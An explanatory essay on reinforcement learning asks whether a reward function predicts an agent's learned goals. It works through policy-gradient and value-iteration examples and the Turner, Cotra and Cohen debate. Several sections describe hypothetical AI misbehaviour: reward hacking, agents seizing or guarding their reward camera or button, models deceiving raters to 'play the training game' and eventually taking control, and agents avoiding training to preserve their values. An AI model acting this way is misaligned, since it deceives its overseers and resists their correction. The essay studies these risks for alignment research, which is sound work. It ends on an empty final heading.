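# Whether knowing a reward function predicts what an agent learns

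## How a reward function trains an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the reward function scores what it did, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers have used this method to teach programs board games and video games, to control robots and, since about 2019, to adapt language models to what people want from them. A designer can read the reward function, or at least run it on examples. It is harder to determine what behaviour or goals the trained system has learned, and AI safety researchers disagree about how much of this anyone could have known from the reward function alone.

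### The basic vocabulary

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot is the agent. The state is the information it uses to choose an action, in this case whether its battery is high or low. Its actions are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, to recharge. A policy maps each state to probabilities of actions. For example, the robot might search nine times in ten when the battery is high and recharge eight times in ten when it is low.

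The reward function in this example gives 1 for each can and −3 each time the battery dies and someone has to rescue the robot. The reward signal is the sequence of numbers the robot receives during training, such as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. If the robot never drains its battery, it never receives a −3, even though the reward function includes that penalty.

Training usually aims at a total over time, called the return:

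G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Its value can change which behaviour is best, so the reward function alone does not specify what the agent is being trained to do. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a maze robot receives a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at every other step. Without discounting (γ = 1), the return is 1 whether the escape takes ten steps or ten thousand, so escaping sooner does not increase it. With γ = 0.9, the return from the start is about 0.39 for escaping on the tenth step and about 0.14 for escaping on the twentieth.

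Whether a reward function can express every task is a separate question. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a designer can always turn a task into rewards for a learning agent. Suppose the designer wants the agent to walk all the way round a small grid, in either direction. If the reward depends only on where the agent is and what it does there (the "Markov" in the title), no reward function makes those two routes better than every other policy, because whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the agent was already walking. Some mismatches between what a designer wants and what the reward function scores therefore arise before training begins.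 The paper also gives a procedure that determines, for any finite environment, whether a suitable reward function exists, and constructs one if it does.

### One update, worked through

Several families of algorithm learn from reward. The one that matters most for language models is the policy gradient, which makes sampled actions more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, builds his account around an update of this shape:

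Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ (theta) stands for the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers that in a neural network are called weights. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in state s. The last factor, the gradient of the logarithm of that probability, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action more likely. R is the reward that followed, and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. After the agent tries an action, the update shifts the parameters towards repeating it, by an amount proportional to the reward.

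A minimal example has one state and two actions, A and B. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), the sigmoid of θ, which is 50% when θ is 0. The reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the learning rate is 1.

If the policy samples A, the gradient of the log-probability of A is one minus the probability of A for a sigmoid, so 0.5. The update is 1 × 1 × 0.5, which raises θ to 0.5 and the probability of A to about 62%. A second sample of A would raise the probability to about 71% and a third to about 76%, with the steps shrinking as A becomes more likely. If the policy samples B instead, the reward is 0, so θ doesn't change.

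Half of the first samples will be A and half B, so the average first update is 0.25, which is also the slope of the expected reward at θ = 0. The two match because the policy gradient is designed to step, on average, in the direction that increases expected reward. In that sense, the algorithm maximises reward.

Working systems usually subtract a baseline from the reward before using it to scale the update. The baseline is often the average score of other attempts at the same problem. A sample of B has zero reward, so without a baseline it would not change the policy. With a baseline of 0.5, it counts as −0.5, and the update pushes the policy away from B, raising the probability of A to about 56%. A sample of A now has the same effect. The average step is still 0.25, but individual steps are less noisy, which is why systems use baselines.

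If we add a third action, C, with a reward of 100, a hundred times A's reward, the best policy would always choose C. But if the initial policy gives C a probability of one in a million, a training run of ten thousand samples has about a 1% chance of ever sampling it. In a run that never does, C's reward has no effect, because each update uses only the reward and gradient of the sampled action. Sampling A still raises its probability to about 62%, and sampling B still changes nothing. Every update would be the same if C's reward were a million or minus a million. Training ends with a policy that almost always picks A, so an observer who predicted C from the reward function would be wrong.

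This outcome depends on C never being sampled. A single sample would bring an update multiplied by 100, and the run might go quite differently. Sutton and Barto therefore generally require a policy to keep some probability on every action, and the theorems that guarantee convergence to the best policy depend on conditions of this kind. That requirement is reasonable in a small problem, but a language model that picks each word or word-piece from a list of tens of thousands has more possible hundred-word replies than any training run could try. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, think many current models probably finish training without certain kinds of reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend) because they never came across them.

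### How this applies to language models

Unlike the agent in the example, which began undecided between A and B, a language model already has strong habits when reinforcement learning starts. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing, then usually train it to imitate examples of good answers. When Lambert applies the vocabulary of reinforcement learning to language models, the state is the prompt, the action is the model's whole reply, and the reward is normally one number for that reply, with no discounting. The grader is whatever produces this number. It may be a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of replies. For mathematics and programming, it is more often a check against the right answer or a set of tests.

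A model's prior, meaning its dispositions before it receives any reward, determines which replies it samples and so which ones the reward can strengthen. Comparing the computing time used for pretraining and reinforcement learning gives some idea of the prior's importance. By Lambert's figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2.8 million hours of processor time to pretrain the base of its R1 model and 147,000 hours, about 5% as much, for the reinforcement learning. That share has since grown, and by 2026 a single experiment on how reinforcement learning scales could take 10,000 to 100,000 hours.

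Developers often deliberately keep the model close to its starting point. The classic method maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities, weighted by a coefficient, β. In the example with two actions and a start at 50%, if β is 1, the policy that maximises this objective chooses A only about 73% of the time, even though A is the better action. Many recent training runs for reasoning models omit the penalty. Predicting the result therefore requires knowing whether a penalty was used, which can't be determined from the reward function.

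A single score for a long reply also doesn't separate the steps that helped from those that didn't. Several widely used algorithms give every word-piece in a reply the same credit. When a model makes a false start, corrects itself and reaches the right answer, the update strengthens the false start along with the correction. Over many samples, a useless step should gain less than a useful one because it also appears in failed replies, but a habit that regularly accompanies success is strengthened whether or not it contributed.

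In some 2026 training recipes, developers use reinforcement learning to train specialist models (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra) and then train one final model to take on all the specialists' skills. Much of the reward functions' effect on the final model is therefore indirect, through the specialists.

### What there is to predict

Someone who asks whether a reward function predicts what an agent learns could be asking about at least three things: the agent's behaviour in the situations it was trained on, its behaviour in new situations, or the motive behind its behaviour in either. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a motive as a pattern in the model's computation that favours whichever actions it represents as leading to some result. The result can be as simple as a closing bracket after an opening one, and the motive need not resemble a human feeling. They offer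 this as a way of describing and predicting a model's choices, and do not claim that an engineer would find a part of the network corresponding to the motive.

Success at the first kind of prediction can leave the others wide open. Suppose a company trains a model to write programs and gives it a reward whenever a set of tests passes. The tests are sound. An observer who has read them predicts that by the end of training the model's programs will pass, and they do. Then a customer gives the model a job in which one test contains a mistake, so that a correct program fails it. The model might write the correct program and report the faulty test, or it might bend the program to fit. Its training record is equally good evidence for both, because in training the two never came apart. (When a model competently pursues the wrong one of two goals that coincided in training, researchers speak of goal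 misgeneralisation.)

If the model bends the program, we know how it behaves in one new situation, but not its motive. It may be trying to pass tests, get a high score from whatever is grading it, or look successful to the customer. It may even treat high scores as a means to something it can get only after the company deploys it. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the motive matters because motives that produce the same behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour afterwards. A model that seeks a high score has a reason to interfere with the grader if it ever gets the chance, whereas a model with a narrow habit of satisfying tests probably does not.

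Much of the argument over these questions comes from confusing what the algorithm optimizes with what the policy pursues. Sutton and Barto write that "the agent always learns to maximize its reward", which is close to right as a description of the algorithm, since the average update is in a direction that increases expected reward. The policy in the example above is one number, θ, and a rule for turning that number into a choice. It does not take reward as an input, so if the reward function were deleted after training, the policy would go on choosing A exactly as before. Whether a policy pursues anything, and what it pursues, depends on the computation that training has produced in it. A policy could pursue reward, and this is a real possibility for a language model that was trained on text about reinforcement learning and can guess that something is grading it. But the fact that the algorithm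 increases expected reward is not enough to show that the policy pursues it.

There are three main views of how well a reward function predicts the policy an agent learns. The first is that a capable enough agent will come to pursue reward itself, so you can learn the agent's goal from the reward function. The second is that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, building up context-specific habits that need not amount to pursuing reward or any other single goal. The third, which Mallen and Shlegeris defend, is that training selects among motives by the behaviour they produce, and that because many motives would have earned the same high reward, the outcome also depends on which of them the model was inclined towards to begin with.

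## The view that the reward function tells you what the agent will pursue

Reinforcement learning textbooks come close to defining an agent's goal as its reward. Sutton and Barto informally describe the goal as maximising the total reward received. They therefore recommend rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program that also earned reward for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. On this view, a capable agent pursues exactly what its reward function scores, even if the designer meant something else, so anyone who reads the function carefully enough can predict what the agent will pursue.

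### Who holds the view

Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis, that a sum of rewards can express any goal, is about what a designer can ask for. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made a bolder claim about what an agent would become. They proposed that maximising a single reward in a rich environment is enough to produce perception, language, planning, social intelligence and most other abilities associated with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about where they are. An agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help and eventually start a pebble-collecting company. Their main evidence is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned the board game Go from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for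 a loss. It discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead, without a separate reward for either.

If Silver and colleagues are right, knowing the reward function helps predict an agent's ends much more than its means. They expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities, so an observer who knows the pebble reward could predict little about how clever the agent will be or which tools it will use, only that it will use them to collect pebbles.

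The hypothesis is about behaviour, however, and Silver and colleagues set aside how the agent works inside. They do not guarantee how much experience it would need, and they accept that learning would fail in some artificial environments. A policy made of a thousand separate habits could gather pebbles very well, and so fit the hypothesis, without representing reward. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects even the behavioural claim. He argues that reward maximisation cannot explain knowledge, language or generalisation, and that the idea largely repeats radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained conduct by its history of reinforcement. Silver and colleagues had already distinguished reinforcement learning from behaviourism on the grounds that a reinforcement learning agent can build and use an internal state.

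Some AI safety researchers make a similar prediction and find it alarming. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analysed an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. Michael Cohen explained the argument in a Hear This Idea interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that reward is the number the camera sends. If the agent then holds a card reading "1" in front of the camera, it receives a reward of 1, as the camera hypothesis predicted. From then on, it has a reason to control the camera and keep people away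 from it. Cohen's agent plans with an explicit model of where its reward comes from, which many trained policies may lack.

The magic box is correct by definition, so no improvement to the reward function would prevent this failure. For that reason Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming", which suggests that a more careful specification would have solved the problem. He accepts that an agent trained only on chess might just try to win at chess, but he says it would need a very strong built-in bias against the rival hypothesis to keep treating winning as the source of reward. This substantially qualifies the view, because an observer who knows the reward function still has to work out whether the agent will pursue what the function measures or the number it receives, and the answer depends on a bias that isn't part of the function.

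### The argument from convergence

For some algorithms, mathematicians have proved that the agent ends up with the policy that maximises reward. Value iteration is a simple case. For example, an agent might be in a corridor of eleven cells. It can pick up a reward of 10 in the first cell or 100 in the last cell, ten steps away, and either reward ends the episode. Walking earns nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9.

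The algorithm keeps a table with one number per cell, an estimate of the most discounted reward that the agent can get from there. Every entry starts at 0. On each sweep through the table, the algorithm recalculates every entry from the previous ones:

V(s) ← max over a of [ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in cell s, and s′ is the cell where that action leads. On the first sweep the last cell gets a value of 100 and the first cell a value of 10. On the second sweep the last cell's neighbour gets 0.9 × 100 = 90. The next cell gets 81 on the third sweep, the one after that 72.9 on the fourth, and so on down the corridor. On the eleventh sweep the first cell's value rises to about 35. Since 35 is more than 10, the best policy passes up the 10 and walks toward the 100. If the larger reward were twenty-two steps away, it would be worth only 9.8 at the start,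 and the best policy would take the 10.

Value iteration needs a full description of the environment. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error, estimates a similar table from experience, and it has a convergence theorem of its own. The usual conditions are these:

- The states and actions are finite in number, and each pair has its own entry in the table.
- The rules of the environment stay the same, the rewards are bounded and the discount factor is below 1.
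- The agent goes on trying every action in every state, without end.
- The learning rates α₁, α₂, … shrink, but not too fast: Σα is infinite and Σα² is finite.

When all of these hold, the table converges to the true values whatever numbers it started with, so the agent's early habits have no lasting effect. An observer who knows the reward function, the discount factor and the environment can then calculate what the agent will eventually do, except when actions tie for the highest value.

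Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objects that no agent in the real world tries every action. If the theorem applied to people, everyone would travel to the other side of the world for an extremely rewarding drug, even if they had never taken it. An AI system that did try every action would soon destroy itself. If an agent never tries seizing control of its own reward, the theorem gives no reason to think it will learn to.

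The gap between the theorem and practice is wide even in harmless settings. Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, so a computer that updated a million of them per second would need about three million years to update each position once. Exploration matters even in tiny problems. In a test Sutton and Barto report on 2,000 problems with ten options each, a learner that always took the option that looked best so far found the best one in only about a third of the problems, while a learner that chose at random one time in ten usually found it.

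They also describe a grid with a cliff along one side, where each step gives a reward of -1 and a fall gives -100. Q-learning learns the shortest route, along the edge. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, accounts for its own random exploratory steps and learns a longer route away from the cliff. The two algorithms eventually learn the same route if exploration gradually stops. Until then, the same reward function leads to two different routes, so predicting the agent's route requires knowing its algorithm.

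Turner's objection means we can't assume that an agent will pursue reward, but it doesn't show that real agents fail to. It is also weaker against agents that can evaluate an action without trying it. Value iteration finds the 100 by calculation, without taking a step down the corridor, and an agent with an accurate enough picture of the world could in principle work out the benefits of controlling its reward in the same way. Turner himself advises keeping any reward button away from an AI until it can understand what pressing the button would do to it, because an early accidental press would reinforce pressing it. So he accepts that an agent could be trained into pressing the button. Whether that happens depends on which actions the agent tries, and when, as well as on how much reward the function assigns to them.

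### The argument from selection

The second argument for the view does without theorems about the limit of infinite training. It has four steps:

1. Training changes a policy in whatever direction raises its score.
2. Across many varied tasks, any aim other than a high score will sometimes cost the policy some score.
3. With enough training, policies that aim at score therefore displace policies with other aims.
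4. A policy that aims at score during training goes on aiming at it afterwards.

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) gives a detailed version of this view. It describes a company that trains a model called Alex on human feedback across a wide range of tasks, until Alex can do scientific research on its own. By then Alex knows that it is a machine learning model and understands the people who rate its work. Whenever the raters are wrong, the answer they believe earns more reward than the true one. For example, a version of Alex trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s would have earned more reward by not saying that the Earth orbits the Sun. More careful raters, or penalties for the lies they catch, would change which answers earn reward, but Alex would still do best by working out what the raters will reward. Cotra calls this "playing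 the training game". Honest obedience could at best earn as much reward, and only if training contained no situation in which Alex could tell that dishonesty would earn more.

Cohen defends the argument by asking whether an agent is really going to get far more reward than any person could "without trying". He gives the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. It cannot know in advance what counts as success in each game, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about what to aim for. The example is persuasive for agents that must discover their goal while acting, but less so for a policy whose task stays the same, because training can build the right behaviour in directly.

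Critics answer that evolution is a counterexample. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who want food, sex, friendship and status, and who use contraception. Few of them try to maximise their genetic fitness. Selecting for something therefore does not always produce agents that aim at it. Silver and colleagues' account of evolution fits this reply rather well. They treat reproductive success as the reward that produced the infant brain, but suggest that the brain then develops by learning from its own internal reward signal.

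Cohen thinks the comparison with evolution makes the critics' case look stronger than it is, because evolution is a slow optimiser and is still changing us. He expects future reinforcement learning algorithms to discard low-scoring policies much faster, and they can also train on simulated cases. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted human motives to them, but an algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate them and correct the policy before any existed. This difference is real, but it applies only where developers train on simulated cases, which the basic policy gradient update does not use.

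Another difference between evolution and AI training may matter more. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not strengthen thoughts about it, whereas a language model has read about reward functions before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner, who had relied on the evolution analogy in 2022, acknowledged in 2025 that he had not appreciated this difference, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce thoughts about reward. The analogy still shows that an agent selected for a high score does not always aim for one, but a single counterexample can't show that any particular AI system is unlikely to do so.

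Turner has another objection, which does not depend on biology. Suppose an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object it ever sees. Selecting for reward then selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things, so a policy that aims at reward has no advantage over one that aims at the goal or at red things.

Defenders reply that varied training breaks such coincidences. Sooner or later the agent meets a red object that isn't the goal, or a rater who prefers a falsehood, and only aiming at reward itself never loses any reward. How much this matters depends on how often other aims earn less. In the two-action example of the previous section, action A earned 1 more than action B, and the average first update was 0.25. The same example can represent aiming at score as action A and honesty as action B, with each treated as a single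 choice. If honesty forfeits the reward in one task in a hundred and the two do equally well in the rest, the average update is 0.0025. If they do equally well in every task, it is zero. An average update of 0.0025 can still decide the outcome over a long enough run, but its size depends on the tasks and the grader's mistakes, so it can't be derived from a general argument about selection.

Cotra agrees with the critics that Alex could end up with a mix of other motives, as humans did, and calls this "very plausible". She argues that once it understood its situation, a model with almost any long-term aim, even a benevolent one, would have reason to play the training game, and its behaviour in the laboratory would look the same as that of a model that wanted reward. She therefore predicts that Alex would eventually try to take control from humans whether or not reward was its ultimate goal.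 If she is right, selection can make a model attend to its reward without making it want reward for its own sake. Someone could then correctly infer from the reward function that the model will try to score well, and still not know what it would do once its score no longer mattered to its plans.

### Where the mathematics leaves the goal open

Even an agent that maximises reward perfectly need not have a goal that anyone can recognise in its reward function. Very different functions can call for the same behaviour. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how a designer can add extra rewards to guide learning without changing which policies are best. The method, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and adjusts the reward for moving from s to s′:

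R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole episode, the additions mostly cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. If the potential is 0 once the episode has ended, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

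In the corridor, this can make the reward function unrecognisable. We can set each cell's potential to the value that value iteration found for it, which is 100 in the last cell, 90 in the one before and about 35 in the first. Under the new function, walking towards the last cell and picking up the 100 both earn 0. Picking up the 10 earns about −25, and turning back also earns a negative reward. Someone who read this function would find no prize at the far end, only penalties for picking up the 10 or turning back. The best policy is still to walk to the end and pick up the 100.

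Although the two functions have the same best policy, they may train different agents. Under the original function, an agent that never wanders as far as the last cell learns to take the 10. Under the new one, its first attempt to take the 10 brings a penalty, which pushes it to try something else. As Abel and colleagues note, researchers have long distinguished between using reward to define the task and using it to leave "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn the task. An observer who looks only for the best policy will miss how the bread crumbs affect what the agent learns.

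A single reward function can also have several best policies. Sutton and Barto describe a gambler who bets on a coin that lands heads 40% of the time. The gambler's reward is 1 for reaching $100 and 0 otherwise. With $51 in hand, staking $1 and staking $49 are exactly equally good, and either gives about a 40% chance of reaching $100 if the gambler plays well afterwards. Two agents could therefore maximise the same reward perfectly while one looked much more cautious than the other.

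Such ties also explain why a reward based only on the current state and action cannot express some tasks, such as the walk round the grid in the previous section. Suppose a designer wants an agent to choose left in one room and right in the other, and doesn't mind which room gets which. If both acceptable policies are optimal, left and right must each be a best choice in both rooms, so going left in both or right in both is also optimal. Abel and colleagues randomly generated tasks of this type, each defined by a set of acceptable policies, in environments with a handful of states and actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the tasks had no reward function that made exactly the acceptable policies optimal. They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that works in all of them.

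A designer can often escape this limit by letting the reward depend on what the agent did earlier, as a grader that reads a language model's whole reply already does. But a reward function that is possible in principle may still be hard to design. The essay *Reward Is Not Enough* gives the example of a songbird that learns to sing by reinforcement and also has to divide its time between practising and finding food. The obvious reward rises with the quality of the song, but then the birds that sing badly and most need practice earn the least reward from practising.

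In one of Abel and colleagues' simplest examples, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward function can make one better than the other, because both always earn the same reward. Much the same is true of situations that could arise but never do in training, such as the faulty test in the previous section or a chance to tamper with the grader.

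## The view that reward shapes computations and does not set a goal

If many goals can fit one reward function, it may be a mistake to look for the agent's goal there. Alex Turner took this position in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay he developed in conversation with Quintin Pope, another AI safety researcher. In their account, each reward changes the agent's network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations, and what the agent ends up wanting, if anything, is a result of those changes. Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests something pleasant, and he proposes replacing it with "cognition-updater".

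In a note added in September 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as the widely used algorithm PPO. These methods adjust the policy directly from sampled actions and their rewards, without learning a model of the environment to plan with. Turner expected to reach similar conclusions about many other designs, but he accepts exceptions such as AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to calculate which actions will bring the most reward and take them.

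### Three separate claims

Turner's position combines a claim about definitions, a claim about what reward functions mean and a prediction about trained systems. Someone could accept any one of them and reject the others.

Turner's claim about definitions is that an agent does not have reward as its target merely because it learned by reinforcement. Turner wrote a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning and still believed the opposite for years. He later challenged Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, for presenting trained agents as reward maximisers in a talk. One reader suggested that Bengio was describing the training algorithm and Turner the trained policy. Turner doubted this, because Bengio's next slide cited the paper by Cohen and colleagues on agents that take control of their reward. Turner is right about the definition, as the two-action policy in the first section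 illustrates.

Turner's second claim is that a reward function is a reinforcement schedule, a plan for which behaviour to strengthen and when, and does not express a goal. Engineers often read its numbers as measures of how good each outcome is, so that a reward for tidying measures how good it is to have the rubbish put away. Turner's main example against this reading is reward shaping. The shaped rewards in the previous section's corridor, for instance, did not measure how good each cell was.

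That example does not cover cases such as a chess program that receives 1 for a win and nothing else. Its designer is using the reward to state a goal, and under the conditions of the convergence theorems the program would eventually play as if it had that goal. Turner's claim is more convincing as a warning that nobody can infer an agent's values directly from its rewards. He therefore advises designers to ask which computations a reward will produce instead of looking for an objective that would be safe to maximise. This is a better question, but he has said that he does not know how to work out the computations from the rewards, so his advice does not yet include a method for answering it.

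Turner predicts that trained systems will not mainly pursue the reward signal. He calls an agent a "reward optimiser" if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. A person eating pizza would fit this definition if they reliably preferred the reward without the pizza to the pizza without the reward. The definition concerns choices, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward. Whether real systems meet it is a factual question that neither of Turner's other claims settles.

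### How reward strengthens a computation

Turner illustrates the mechanism with a robot that collects rubbish. Whenever the robot puts something in the bin, a person presses a button that delivers reward. The learning algorithm then determines which parts of the network to change and by how much, a step called credit assignment. The network was probably processing the rubbish and the bin while the robot tidied, so the update strengthens computations such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, grab it". If nothing in the network represented the button or the reward, the update had no computation about them to strengthen.

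A small example makes this exact. Suppose the robot decides whether to grab by adding up two influences:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The probability of grabbing is 1/(1 + e^−z), as in the first section. The feature x₁ is 1 when the network detects rubbish, and x₂ is 1 when it represents the thought that grabbing will lead to a button press. The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much each feature counts. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the robot grabs about 73% of the time when it sees rubbish.

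With a learning rate of 1, a grab that earns a reward of 1 changes each weight by (1 − 0.73) times its feature. If the robot was not thinking about the button, w₁ rises to about 1.27 and w₂ stays at 0. If it was, w₂ also rises, to about 0.27, and the robot becomes a little more inclined to act on thoughts about reward. The thought's weight rises as much as the rubbish detector's, even though the thought had no influence on the grab because its weight was 0.

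Turner uses a comparison to explain why a robot wouldn't think about reward early in training. A robot working in a blue room could just as easily think that tidying leads to seeing a blue wall, and nobody expects it to become obsessed with blue walls. The comparison holds at the start of training, since an untrained robot has no more reason to think about reward than about walls. It fails once the robot has both thoughts, because a correct belief about reward stays tied to reward in every room, whereas a few weeks of work in green rooms would separate blue walls from reward.

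Turner's original essay stated that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 he added a correction saying this is not true in general. The gradient measures which small changes to the weights would have made the action more likely, and those changes need not involve the computation that produced the action.

The two can differ if we replace the second feature with a unit that the network has not yet learned to switch on. The unit's output is v × s, where s is 1 when the person's hand is in view and v is a weight that starts at 0, so the unit outputs 0 at first. Suppose the network's weight on that output happens to be 2 already. After the same rewarded grab, the rubbish detector's contribution to z rises from 1 to about 1.27, while the new unit's contribution rises from 0 to about 1.08. The new unit's contribution grows four times as much, even though the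 unit was off during the grab and the detector caused it.

Gradient descent must be able to build computations that a network doesn't already have. Critics of the essay pointed out that language models learned to process the meanings of words even though they started from random weights, with no such computation to strengthen. Turner replies that updates still build most easily on what a network already represents. For example, an animal that runs from wolves can readily learn to run from bears. A network that learns to leave a maze must distinguish exits from walls to choose its steps, but it doesn't need to represent the memory location that holds the reward.

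This is plausible, but it weakens the claim from a rule to a tendency. Reward can strengthen thoughts about reward that were not active when the agent acted, if a small change to the network would produce them. The size of that change depends on the network before training, so on this view an observer needs to know about that network as well as the reward function to predict what the agent learns.

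### Why an agent might leave the button alone

Suppose that after long training, the robot discovers that pressing the button would cause an update. It can correctly predict that pressing the button would make it more likely to press it again. Turner asks why that would appeal to the robot, since training has given it an interest in rubbish and none in being updated.

Turner then argues that the robot would have a reason to avoid the button. Pressing it would lead the robot to care about button presses and collect less rubbish, which is a bad outcome by its present values. The same reasoning applies to almost any aim, because giving up an aim rarely helps to achieve it. Turner thinks this is why most people do not seek direct stimulation of the brain's reward circuits. They care about particular things, such as their dogs, and can see that the stimulation would make them stop caring about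 those things.

The argument works only if the robot acquires stable values before it learns about the button, foresees how an update would change it, and acts on that forecast. The need for foresight is a problem because the essay's stated scope is model-free training, which does not supply a planner, so the network would have to develop one on its own. Large language models may well have done so, but an agent with that much foresight can predict its rewards as well as its future values, and might plan for either.

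In a discussion of the essay, Turner gave an example of how such an agent could resist training. An agent that has learned to value raspberries, which earn a reward of 1, comes across a maze containing a blueberry that would earn 100. It foresees that training would replace its interest in raspberries if it ate the blueberry, so it never enters the maze. The blueberry then has no effect on the agent, like action C in the first section, but here the agent itself prevents the sample from occurring.

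Yet a trained agent that wants to protect its values could either avoid or pursue reward, depending on what the update strengthens. If the update strengthens the specific impulse to go for blueberries, an agent that wants to keep its love of raspberries should stay away from the blueberry. If the update strengthens the whole policy that earned the reward, the agent should eat the blueberry to preserve that policy, including its love of raspberries. Cotra called the second case playing the training game.

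Avoidance also works only if the agent can stay away from the temptation, as it can with a single button or a blueberry in a maze. Raters' mistakes of the kind Cotra described can turn up in almost any task, so a language model trained on human feedback cannot avoid them.

Finally, an agent that does not want reward might still try to control the button. Pope remarked that the robot would probably do so to prevent updates it would not endorse. He classed this as power-seeking, not reward-seeking, but a designer who found the robot guarding its button would have trouble telling which motive it had.

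### Evidence from people

Turner regards humans as the strongest remaining evidence for reward optimisers. Some people value reward strongly and many value it a little, which his mechanism can explain. If someone thinks about how pleasurable a slice of pizza will be and then eats it, the reward strengthens that thought, and after enough repetitions the person acts for the sake of reward more often. The person is also thinking about friends and the way to the restaurant, so reward strengthens those thoughts too. Turner therefore expects advanced agents to value reward as a secondary motive.

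In a footnote to the essay, Turner says he thinks most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, unless they were very hungry. This is close to the choice he uses to define a reward optimiser. He adds that he does not know how pleasure relates to the signal that drives learning in the brain, so the concession does not quite contradict his prediction.

People's reluctance to take addictive drugs is also ambiguous. It may show that they are protecting other values, as Turner believes, or only that addiction is a poor way to get reward over a lifetime. Human motives probably have sources besides reinforcement learning, so under either reading, this reluctance isn't strong evidence about a network trained on a score.

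### Whether broad training favours thoughts about reward

Turner himself raised another difficulty. If an agent learns to solve mazes and to write sonnets, its maze-solving habits help only in mazes, but thinking about what earns reward could help with both. Every task might then strengthen the same reward-focused computation. He answered that broad training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded tasks.

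*Physics of RL*, an essay of March 2026, examines this possibility with a simple mathematical model. It writes the average reward on one type of task as

J = pS + (1 − p)L

Here p is the probability that the agent reasons about how to get reward, S is its average reward when it does, and L is its average reward when it relies on task-specific habits. Each is a sigmoid of an adjustable number, so the gradient pushes the agent towards reward-focused reasoning with a strength of p(1 − p)(S − L). The push is weak if such reasoning is rare or earns little more reward than the habits do.

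Suppose, for example, that the agent reasons about reward in one attempt in a thousand, and that S is 0.7 and L is 0.5. The push towards reward-focused reasoning is about 0.0002. The push to improve the task-specific habits, calculated the same way, is about 0.25, more than a thousand times stronger. The habits will soon improve until L equals S, at which point training no longer pushes the agent to think about reward.

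The result can change when there are many types of task. If reward-focused reasoning carries over perfectly from one task to another and the habits do not carry over at all, a hundred tasks push towards the reasoning with a combined strength of about 0.02, while each set of habits still improves at 0.25. With ten thousand tasks the combined strength is about 2, and reward-focused reasoning can become common before the habits catch up.

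*Physics of RL* runs the full model and finds that the rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be before it takes over. The relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the required number of tasks by about the same factor.

The result assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as direct skill does. The model also treats every attempt as either wholly focused on reward or not focused on it at all, and assumes that what the agent learns in one mode is useless in the other, which *Physics of RL* acknowledges is unrealistic. The paper proposes experiments on language models to measure these quantities but does not report any. Being useful across many tasks would not be enough to favour reasoning about reward, since arithmetic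 is also useful across many tasks and an agent can get better at it without thinking about its reward.

Still, the model weakens Turner's reply. Broad training rewards every computation that gets the tasks done, but computations that work across many tasks can grow faster than those that work on only one. If the model's assumptions hold, two agents trained on equally accurate reward functions could differ in how much they think about reward because one trained on more kinds of task.

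### What Turner withdrew

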